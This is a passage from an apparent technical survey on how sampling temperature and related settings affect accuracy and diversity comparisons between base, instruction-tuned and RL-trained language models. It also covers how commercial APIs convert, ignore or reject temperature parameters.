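| Llemma-7B | Pretrained, mathematics model | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5 |
| Llemma-7B, MATH version | Fine-tuned for the task | 0.7–1.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained | 0.5–0.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5 |

For Mistral-7B, the best temperature was lowest for the pretrained model, higher for the instruction-tuned model and highest for the model tuned for the task. But the increase from pretrained to instruction-tuned was small, and for Llama-3.1-8B the best temperature was lower for the instruction-tuned model than for the pretrained one. Most of the difference between models came from specialised fine-tuning.

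Du and colleagues then measured each model's average token entropy on its own answers at a temperature of 0.5. Models with lower entropy had higher best temperatures, with a correlation of −0.895 on MATH and −0.777 on MBPP. They interpret entropy as a measure of how far a task is from what the model was trained on, so that a specialised model can explore more while staying coherent. Sharpening would also produce this correlation, because it lowers a model's entropy and raises its best temperature, so the correlation doesn't favour either explanation. Under both, a low shared temperature is furthest below the best setting for the sharpest models when many answers are combined.

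Two details of the setup limit the comparison. The pretrained and instruction-tuned models received four worked examples in the prompt, while the models tuned for the task received none. On MATH, the program sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which keeps very unlikely tokens out of the text at high temperatures. Without that limit, a best temperature range that reaches 1.5 would probably be narrower.

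### Finding a temperature without known answers

A search for the best accuracy needs problems with known answers. Du and colleagues propose a method called TURN that needs only the questions:

1. Pick a question at random and have the model answer it once at each temperature, from 0 upwards in steps of 0.1.
2. Compute the average token entropy of each answer.
3. Repeat this many times and average the entropies at each temperature.
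4. Take the logarithm of these averages and plot it against temperature.
5. Find the lowest temperature at which the curve begins to bend upwards, meaning that its second derivative becomes positive. This is the entropy turning point.
6. Use that temperature for majority voting, or add 0.1 for best-of-N.

Best-of-N gets the extra 0.1 because it needs only one correct answer, so it can tolerate more wrong ones than majority voting can. On MATH, the midpoint of the best temperature range averaged 0.78 for best-of-N and 0.68 for majority voting across the same 13 models.

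Below the turning point, entropy grows slowly as the model spreads its choices over more of the sensible tokens. Above it, entropy rises sharply. To find out why, Du and colleagues fixed the text to the greedy answer and recomputed the entropy along it at each temperature. This entropy stayed low at temperatures where the entropy of freely sampled text rose sharply. The sharp rise therefore comes mostly from the text the model has already written, since one bad token makes the next choices more uncertain.

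They reproduced the jump in a simulation with ten proper tokens and 30,000 improper ones whose scores are about 10 lower. If the proper tokens all had the same score, the chance of drawing an improper one at the start would be 0.2% at a temperature of 0.7 and 12% at 1.0. In the simulation, each improper token drawn raises the error probability from $p$ to $1-(1-p)^\alpha$, and each proper token lowers it from $p$ to $p^\alpha$, though never below its starting value. With $\alpha = 2$, an error probability of 10% rises to 19% after one improper token and 34% after two.

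TURN's choice fell within the best range for 12 of 13 models on MATH and 11 of 13 on MBPP. Going by the published ranges, a fixed temperature would have done at least as well, with 0.7 hitting the range for 12 models on MATH and 0.9 for 12 on MBPP. Compared with a full search, TURN loses 0.3 points of accuracy on MATH and 0.6 on MBPP, while the best fixed temperature loses 0.8 and 0.9. TURN also needs no answer key, and about 40 sampled questions were enough in a test with one model.

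The turning point might also suit comparisons of diversity, since it estimates how high a model's temperature can go before its text becomes incoherent. Du and colleagues tested it only on accuracy.

### How the best temperature changes with the number of attempts

The best temperature often rises with the number of attempts, as it did in the early work on code models. The usual explanation, that more attempts reward more variety, is incomplete, as *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) shows, building on a remark by Slocum and colleagues. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. This increases with $p$ for every $k$, so for any single problem the same temperature is best however many attempts the model gets.

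The best temperature for a whole benchmark can still change, because problems have different best temperatures and $k$ determines which problems affect the score. With many attempts, a model solves the easy problems at almost any temperature, so the score depends on the hard ones.

Jeong gives two examples in which $t$ is a temperature between 0 and 1. In the first row of the table below, half the problems have a success rate of $0.60 - 0.30t$ and half have $0.25 + 0.15t$. In the second, a fifth of the problems have $0.70 - 0.60t$ and the rest have $0.20 + 0.60t$.

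| Benchmark | Best $t$ for $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Very large $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat hurts half the problems | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Heat hurts a fifth of the problems | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

On the second benchmark, the best temperature falls as $k$ grows. With one attempt, a higher temperature raises the score because it helps on four problems in five. But at $t = 1$ the success rate on the other fifth is only 10%, and with more attempts it is mainly these problems that limit the score.

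Jeong proves that the best temperature cannot fall with $k$ if two conditions hold. A higher temperature must have a proportionally larger benefit, or smaller cost, on problems with lower success rates, and the score must have a single peak at every $k$. The paper contains no experiments with language models, so it is unclear how often real benchmarks meet these conditions. Researchers can avoid the issue by retuning each model's temperature for every $k$, as in the comparison of models with different pretraining.

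Orly and colleagues work out which problems matter at a given number of attempts. For a problem that takes about $H$ attempts to solve, one more attempt after $K$ raises the chance of success by

$$\frac{1}{H}\,e^{-K/H}$$

which is largest when $H = K$. A model with 100 attempts will almost certainly solve a problem with a success rate of one in three at any reasonable temperature, and will probably fail on one with a rate of one in 10,000. The choice of temperature mostly affects problems with a rate of around one in a hundred.

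The choice of tuning data therefore matters less than one might expect. Orly and colleagues randomly changed the weight of easy and hard questions, tuned the temperature on the reweighted mixture, and tested it on the original. Even with severe distortion, about 90% of the trials lost less than a tenth of the score. However, the tuning and test questions came from the same benchmark. In the results of Du and colleagues, the best range for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.3 to 0.7 on MATH and 0.7 to 1.1 on MBPP. Part of that shift may come from the change from majority voting to best-of-N, but using a temperature tuned on mathematics for code would still be risky.

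### An RL model at one temperature, its starting model at many

The choice of setting also affects conclusions about reinforcement learning. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, which its developers made by training Qwen3-4B further with reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues call Qwen3-4B the base model, but it is the released version, which had already gone through alignment training.

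Wu and colleagues sampled Polaris at a temperature of 1.4, as its developers advised, on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Qwen3-4B narrowed the gap with Polaris as the number of samples grew, but it caught up only when they pooled its samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.4. Qwen3-4B then failed on problems 14, 15 and 28, and Polaris failed on problems 13, 14 and 15.

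However, the experiment pooled samples from several temperatures only for Qwen3-4B. Polaris might also have solved more problems that way. The experiment shows that a single temperature understated how many problems Qwen3-4B could solve, but not that the two models can solve equally many.

Wu and colleagues also tested pooling on four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks. Pooling samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.2 solved 7.3 percentage points more problems than sampling at 0.6 alone. It also used about 12 times as much computation, because they drew 1,024 samples at each temperature above 0. To check whether the extra samples explained the gain, they drew 13,312 samples from Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 0.7 on AIME 2025. After GPT-5 checked the reasoning and rejected lucky guesses, the model solved no more problems than it had with 1,024 samples, while pooling gained 6.67 percentage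 points in the same comparison. This is good evidence for pooling, although the gain amounts to only two problems.

Chance could also make a model appear to solve different problems at different temperatures. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-4B solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a set of 1,024 samples would still contain no successes about 14% of the time.

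Orly and colleagues compared pooling samples from several temperatures with sampling at a single temperature, using the same total number of attempts for both. The best possible mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared when they tuned the single temperature to the number of attempts. Spreading the attempts evenly over all temperatures, as Wu and colleagues do, was usually slightly worse than using a well-tuned single temperature.

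The reason is that pooling wastes attempts. Suppose two problems each have a success rate of 2% at their own best temperature and almost zero at the other's, and both have a rate of 1.5% at a temperature in between. With 100 attempts at the middle temperature, the model solves each problem 78% of the time. With 50 attempts at each of the two best temperatures, it solves each only 64% of the time. Splitting the attempts helps only if the middle temperature cuts the success rate by more than about half, and for most questions of similar difficulty, the good temperatures overlap too much for that to happen.

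Orly and colleagues left out questions whose success rate stayed below one in a thousand at every temperature, so pooling samples across temperatures may still help with the rarest successes. For most comparisons between a base and an aligned model, one well-tuned temperature for each model should be enough. If a researcher pools samples, both models should get the same temperatures and the same number of attempts.

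### An RL model at three temperatures

Yue and colleagues found that base models often overtake their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts at the same temperature. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, saw a similar pattern when they compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a true base model, with a version they trained from it using GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, the trained model scored 19.8% with one attempt and the base model scored 10.3%. With 256 attempts, the two were about level, at 61.40% for the trained model and 61.64% for the base model.

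They then sampled the trained model at two other temperatures:

| Temperature of the RL model | Its pass@256 | Lead of the base model at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 58.25% | 3.4 points |
| 0.6 | 61.40% | 0.2 points |
| 0.8 | 59.10% | 2.5 points |

The shared temperature of 0.6 happened to be the best of the three for the trained model. A researcher who had sampled the trained model at 0.4 or 0.8 would have reported that reinforcement learning reduced coverage, rather than that the two models tied. However, the drop from 0.6 to 0.8 is fewer than three problems out of 120, so the trained model's best temperature is uncertain.

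The check suggests that an unsuitable temperature for the trained model did not cause the tie. But Zhang and colleagues did not try other temperatures for the base model, so they tuned only one of the two models. If the base model has a better setting than 0.6, it would be ahead at 256 attempts.

In the study, the check served as a comparison for a hybrid that Zhang and colleagues had built. The hybrid samples from the base model except where the two models' most likely tokens differ. At those positions, about 4% of the text, it uses the trained model's top token. With one attempt, the hybrid scored 19.0%, nearly matching the trained model and keeping most of the accuracy gained in training. With 256 attempts, it reached 67.5%, and none of the three temperatures brought the trained model close to that coverage. The hybrid requires running both models at every step, so it is more a diagnostic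 tool than a practical alternative.

### Tuning for diversity with a floor under quality

Hou and Tang (2026) tuned for diversity more directly in *Many Solutions, One Answer*. They gave six open models puzzles with a small, known number of correct solutions and asked for any one solution. Their diversity measure, breadth, is the inverse Simpson index of the valid answers divided by the number of solutions. If a model splits its answers evenly between two of a puzzle's four solutions, its breadth is 50%.

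For some of the models, they looked for what they call a validity-preserving temperature. They tried the model's usual temperature plus 0.5 and plus 1.0, both with a min-p of 0.1, and kept the highest that passed a validity test. A temperature passed if the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for the change in validity stayed above −3 points on symbolic puzzles and −5 points on logic grid puzzles. If neither passed, as happened with gpt-oss-20b on the grid puzzles, the model had no validity-preserving temperature.

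On the symbolic puzzles, the reported differences imply that this tuning raised breadth by only about 1 point for Qwen3-1.7B, 4 for OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and 3 for gpt-oss-20b. Shuffling the labels and facts in the puzzle for each request raised breadth by 28, 37 and 30 points. The models could therefore produce the other solutions, but rarely did so when only the temperature was raised.

The rule may also miss better settings. For gpt-oss-20b, raising the temperature by only 0.25, without min-p, increased breadth by about 7 points and kept nearly all answers valid. The min-p cut probably removed some of the less likely tokens that lead to other solutions. If this setting had been among the candidates, the rule could have selected it by choosing the passing setting with the most breadth instead of the one with the highest temperature.

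Larger temperature increases still require some kind of cut. Raising the temperature by 0.5 with no cut lowered validity by 87 points for OLMo and 91 for gpt-oss-20b. The same increase made no difference for Qwen3-1.7B, whose usual settings include a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95.

This method is also hard to apply to base models. Hou and Tang tried to include the Olmo 3 base model and two versions trained from it with reinforcement learning alone, but only 7% to 17% of these models' outputs were valid, too few for the study. An absolute minimum validity rate would exclude such models. A minimum set relative to each model's usual rate would include them, but the diversity of their few valid answers would then be compared with that of other models' mostly valid answers. Easier tasks or worked examples in the prompt might help a base model reach a common minimum.

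### Searching harder for one model than for another

Even with a sensible criterion, tuning favours the model that gets more of it. Suppose that two models are equally good, that changing the setting affects neither, and that chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of about 1 point. A single measurement is right on average, but the best of two is too high by an average of about 0.6 points, and the best of ten by about 1.5. A researcher who tries ten settings for one model and one for the other will therefore tend to find a difference that doesn't exist. Choosing the setting on one set of problems and reporting the score on another removes this error. But when the setting does affect performance, the model tried at more settings still has a real advantage, because the researcher is more likely to find a good one for it.

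The published dispute over min-p shows how this can happen, though it concerns sampling methods rather than base and aligned models. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p and reported better quality and more diversity than with older methods, especially at high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence and disagreed.

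They found that Nguyen and colleagues, in a test of creative writing with an AI judge, had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain temperature sampling. The original paper also reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01% instead of 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07% instead of 50.43%). With the opposite choices, top-p would have had the higher win rate.

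Schaeffer and colleagues then compared the sampling methods on GSM8K, giving each the same number of settings to search. They ran base and instruction-tuned models from several families at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six values each of min-p, top-p and top-k. For every number of settings from 1 to 100, they repeatedly drew that many at random for each method and recorded the best score. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the original authors objected that the prompts used a format meant only for Llama models. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher for 2 of 12 models.

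This is a good way to equalise search effort, but GSM8K is a weak test of what min-p is for. Each problem has one right answer and the score counts a single attempt, so the best settings are probably at low temperatures, where all these methods produce similar text. The sweep shows that min-p does not raise a model's best accuracy on such problems. It gives little evidence about diversity at high temperatures, where Slocum and colleagues found that min-p kept text readable for much longer than top-p did.

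More relevant evidence comes from a new study that Nguyen and colleagues ran in response to the criticism, in which people rated the quality and diversity of stories. Schaeffer and colleagues report that min-p beat the other methods in some conditions at temperatures of 2 and 3, but that it was rated lower there than at milder settings. Min-p would look better in a comparison at a shared high temperature, but would show no clear advantage if each method were compared at its best setting.

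A fair comparison of base and aligned models can require more than trying the same number of settings for each. As in a temperature sweep, each model's range also has to extend past the setting where that model performs best, and the settings have to be close enough together to find it.

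## What the temperature setting means in released and deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used open models that the researchers ran themselves, so a temperature of 1.0 left the token scores unchanged. Users of a commercial model send requests to the provider through an API (application programming interface), and the provider decides what to do with any temperature they include. Some providers convert the number, some ignore it, and some reject the request. Even with an open model, the software that runs it can fill in settings that the researcher didn't choose.

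### A requested temperature of 1.0 that becomes 0.3

DeepSeek describes such a conversion in its model card for V3-0324, an open chat model from March 2025. The company set the temperature to 0.3 on its website and in its app. Many developers left the API's temperature at the default of 1.0, so DeepSeek multiplied requested temperatures from 0 to 1 by 0.3, which turned 1.0 into 0.3 and 0.5 into 0.15.

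The API for V3-0324 converts a requested temperature of 1.0 to 0.3, so its outputs are less varied than those of a local copy run at 1.0. If the model gave four tokens the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the local copy would have 3.6 effective choices and the API copy 2.3. A researcher who runs a base model locally, samples V3-0324 through the API, and reports "T = 1" for both has compared a base model at 1.0 with an aligned model at 0.3. The measured gap then includes the effect of the conversion as well as any effect of training.

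The conversion also compresses a temperature sweep from 0 to 1 into actual temperatures from 0 to 0.3, where most models produce fairly repetitive output. The model could seem almost insensitive to temperature because the actual temperature hardly changed.

For studying the responses people receive, though, the converted default is more useful than a true 1.0 because it matches the temperature on DeepSeek's website. The website also adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) containing the current date, so matching the temperature doesn't fully reproduce the website's setup.

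V3-0324's weights are public, so a researcher can check the conversion by sampling the model locally at 0.3 and comparing the results with the API's at 1.0. With a closed model, an outsider has no local copy to compare, and the sampler may use a different temperature from the one requested.

### Temperature settings that users can't change

Users of many recent commercial models can't adjust the temperature. Anthropic removed the option in stages. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, accepted a temperature or a top-p value but not both. With Claude Sonnet 5, any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k causes an error, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. The *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* also lists sampling parameters among the settings that cause errors.

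Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* recommends leaving out all three parameters and guiding the model with prompts instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, for two models released in November 2026, also tells developers to omit them and warns that some values cause an error.

Google deprecated the same three parameters on July 21, 2026. Google Cloud's stated reason for its Gemini 3 models is that "the model manages its own sampling for optimal results", and its checklists for moving to Gemini 4 include removing the parameters. The software developer Schmalbach reports that, according to Google's guide, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the parameters, and future generations will reject requests that contain them.

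In OpenAI's GPT-5 series, whether users can set the temperature depends on whether the model reasons before answering. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 got an error because the model supported only the default of 1. According to a user's table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none". A temperature sweep of GPT-5.2 can therefore describe only the model without reasoning, and its answers may be more or less varied when it reasons first. These posts concern models older than GPT-6, which may have different rules.

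A temperature setting that the provider ignores is more likely to mislead a researcher than one that it rejects. Anthropic's API returns an error when a request to Claude Sonnet 5 contains a non-default temperature. But OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies, ignores the temperature for this model, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher who tried different temperatures through OpenRouter would draw every sample from the same distribution. The resulting flat curve would look like those of trained models that barely respond to temperature, and the researcher might wrongly attribute the flatness to alignment.

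| Model and route | What happens to a requested temperature | What a sweep would measure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-0324, DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek converts it | A narrower range than the researcher requested |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's API | Anthropic rejects non-default values | Nothing |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenRouter | OpenRouter ignores it | The same distribution at every point |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's API | The model ignores it | The same distribution at every point |
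| GPT-5.2, OpenAI's API | OpenAI accepts it with reasoning off | The model without reasoning |

A quick way to check whether a provider applies the temperature setting is to send the same prompt several times at temperature 0. If the setting works, the answers should be nearly identical. If they vary as much as they do at other temperatures, the provider is probably ignoring it.

A study that runs several closed models at their "default temperature" compares products, each at a setting its provider chose. Even if the documented default is 1, the provider may convert the temperature to a different value or apply top-p truncation.

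The model behind a name can also change. On October 8, 2026, Google began routing Gemini API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, where the temperature setting has no effect. A researcher whose sweep of 3.5 Flash ran past that date would have sampled from both models.

### Reasoning effort as a new shared setting

Many of these models have a different setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Anthropic calls it effort and Google calls it the thinking level. Its default also differs between models. Anthropic's default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Claude Fable 5.2, while Google Cloud's is medium for Gemini 4 Carbon and high for Gemini 4 Neon.

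Choosing the same level for two models doesn't equalise them either. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking than on Claude Sonnet 5. Similarly, the same temperature can affect two models differently.

It's unclear how much a model's reasoning effort level affects diversity, since turning off reasoning in the Olmo 3 Think models had very different effects on different tasks. A study of deployed models should therefore report the effort level, even if it used the default.

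### Settings that come with an open model

Researchers who run an open model themselves can control the sampling if they set every parameter. Developers often release a model with a file of recommended generation settings, and these recommendations vary widely. For example, the recommended temperature is 1.0 for the Olmo 3 base model and 1.4 for Polaris.

Some inference software, which runs a model and samples its tokens, loads that file automatically. Modular's software fills in any parameter the user leaves unset from the model's file or, failing that, from the software's general defaults. Modular's example sets only the temperature, to 0.7, and leaves the other parameters to be filled in this way.

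A researcher who leaves the temperature unset and reports "default settings" may have sampled the base and aligned models at different temperatures. This is similar to tuning the settings separately for each model, except that the developers chose them and the researcher may not know what they were optimising. They may have wanted accurate answers from one model and varied text from the other.

If a researcher sets only the temperature, the two models can still use different top-p values from their files. Suppose the researcher sets the temperature to 1.0 for both models, but the aligned model's file contains a top-p of 0.8 and the base model's file contains no cut. In the earlier four-token example, where training cubes the base model's probabilities, the base model keeps all four tokens and has 3.60 effective choices, while the aligned model keeps two and has 1.84. The ratio is 1.96, compared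 with 1.48 if neither model had a cut. The researcher could truthfully report a temperature of 1.0 for both models, but part of the gap would come from a top-p value missing from the paper.

The remedy is to set temperature, top-p, top-k and any other sampling parameter explicitly for both models, including the ones that should be off. Otherwise, another group that runs the same script with different software may get different sampling settings. It also helps to log the values the software actually used.

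### What repeated samples can measure

When the temperature is fixed, the token probabilities are hidden and the base model is unreleased, a researcher can still send the same prompt many times. Each answer should come from a separate request. If a model writes ten answers in one response, the later answers depend on the earlier ones and can avoid repeating them, as West and Potts found with random integers. Gemini 4 also requires separate requests, because Google Cloud tells developers to remove the parameter that asks for several candidate answers at once.

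For short answers, the share of matching pairs is a simple measure of diversity. Suppose a model gives one answer 12 times in 20 requests, a second answer 5 times and a third 3 times. Of the 190 possible pairs of answers, 66 + 10 + 3 = 79 match, or 42%. The inverse of this share, called the inverse Simpson index or effective number of answers, is about 2.4.

If an answer has a probability of 1%, a researcher needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it, so twenty samples without it are weak evidence that the model never gives it. When answers are long, nearly every sample is worded differently, so the researcher has to group answers by meaning or compare their embeddings.

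These measurements describe the variety that users of the API receive, including the effect of any settings the provider applies. Researchers can use them to estimate, for example, how often two students who enter the same essay question get the same argument. If the students use a chat app, the samples should come from the app, since its system prompt and settings may differ from the API's.

### Why the samples can't isolate alignment

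Low diversity in a deployed model could come from training or from the provider's settings. In the simplest case, training raises the base model's probabilities to a power $\alpha$, and the provider then samples at temperature $T$. The output probabilities are

$$p_i \propto b_i^{\,\alpha/T}$$

where $b_i$ is the base model's probability for token $i$. Even a researcher who knew every $b_i$ could learn only the ratio $\alpha/T$ from the samples.

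Suppose the base model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the deployed model picks them about 67%, 26%, 7% and 1% of the time. Training may have raised the probabilities to the power 3.33, with the provider sampling at temperature 1.0, or it may have left them unchanged, with the provider sampling at 0.3, as DeepSeek did. Both cases produce the same distribution, so no number of samples could distinguish them.

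Without the base model, the researcher doesn't know the $b_i$ either. If a model's answers to a prompt are all alike, its base model may already have been repetitive on that prompt. The researcher also can't match entropy or sweep the temperature to rule out simple sharpening, because the provider has locked the temperature.

An open base model from another developer is a poor substitute for the deployed model's own base model. A researcher could lower the open model's temperature until its short answers are as varied as the deployed model's, then compare which answers each model gives. But the two models also differ in pretraining data and size, so the researcher couldn't attribute the remaining differences to alignment.

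According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 has carried a watermark on some platforms since November 3, 2026, but may not carry it if the request changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Some text watermarks influence which tokens the program draws. If Anthropic's does, changing the temperature on Sonnet 4.6 could also remove the watermark's effect on sampling.

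### Comparisons that remain possible

Some closed models return token probabilities. The request format in Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, for example, includes fields for returning log-probabilities. A researcher can use the returned values to calculate the probabilities of one-token answers at another temperature, without controlling the sampler. If two answers have probabilities of 90% and 10%, doubling the temperature would change them to 75% and 25%. The calculation works only if the provider reports the values before any top-p cut and they cover nearly all of the probability. It doesn't extend to long answers, because a different early token changes the probabilities of every later token.

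Researchers can also run controlled experiments on a locked model by changing only the prompt. To test whether an instruction to be original makes stories more varied, they can send requests with and without it in random order, so that any change on the provider's side affects both groups alike. A difference larger than chance would then come from the instruction. Comparing two successive releases reveals less about causes, because the developer may have changed pretraining, alignment training and sampling settings together.

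With an open model such as V3-0324, a researcher can separate part of the provider's effect from the model's. Sampling the model locally with the website's system prompt, at both 0.3 and 1.0, would show how much of the repetition in DeepSeek's chat answers comes from the low temperature. Measuring how much of the rest comes from alignment would still require comparing the model with its base model.
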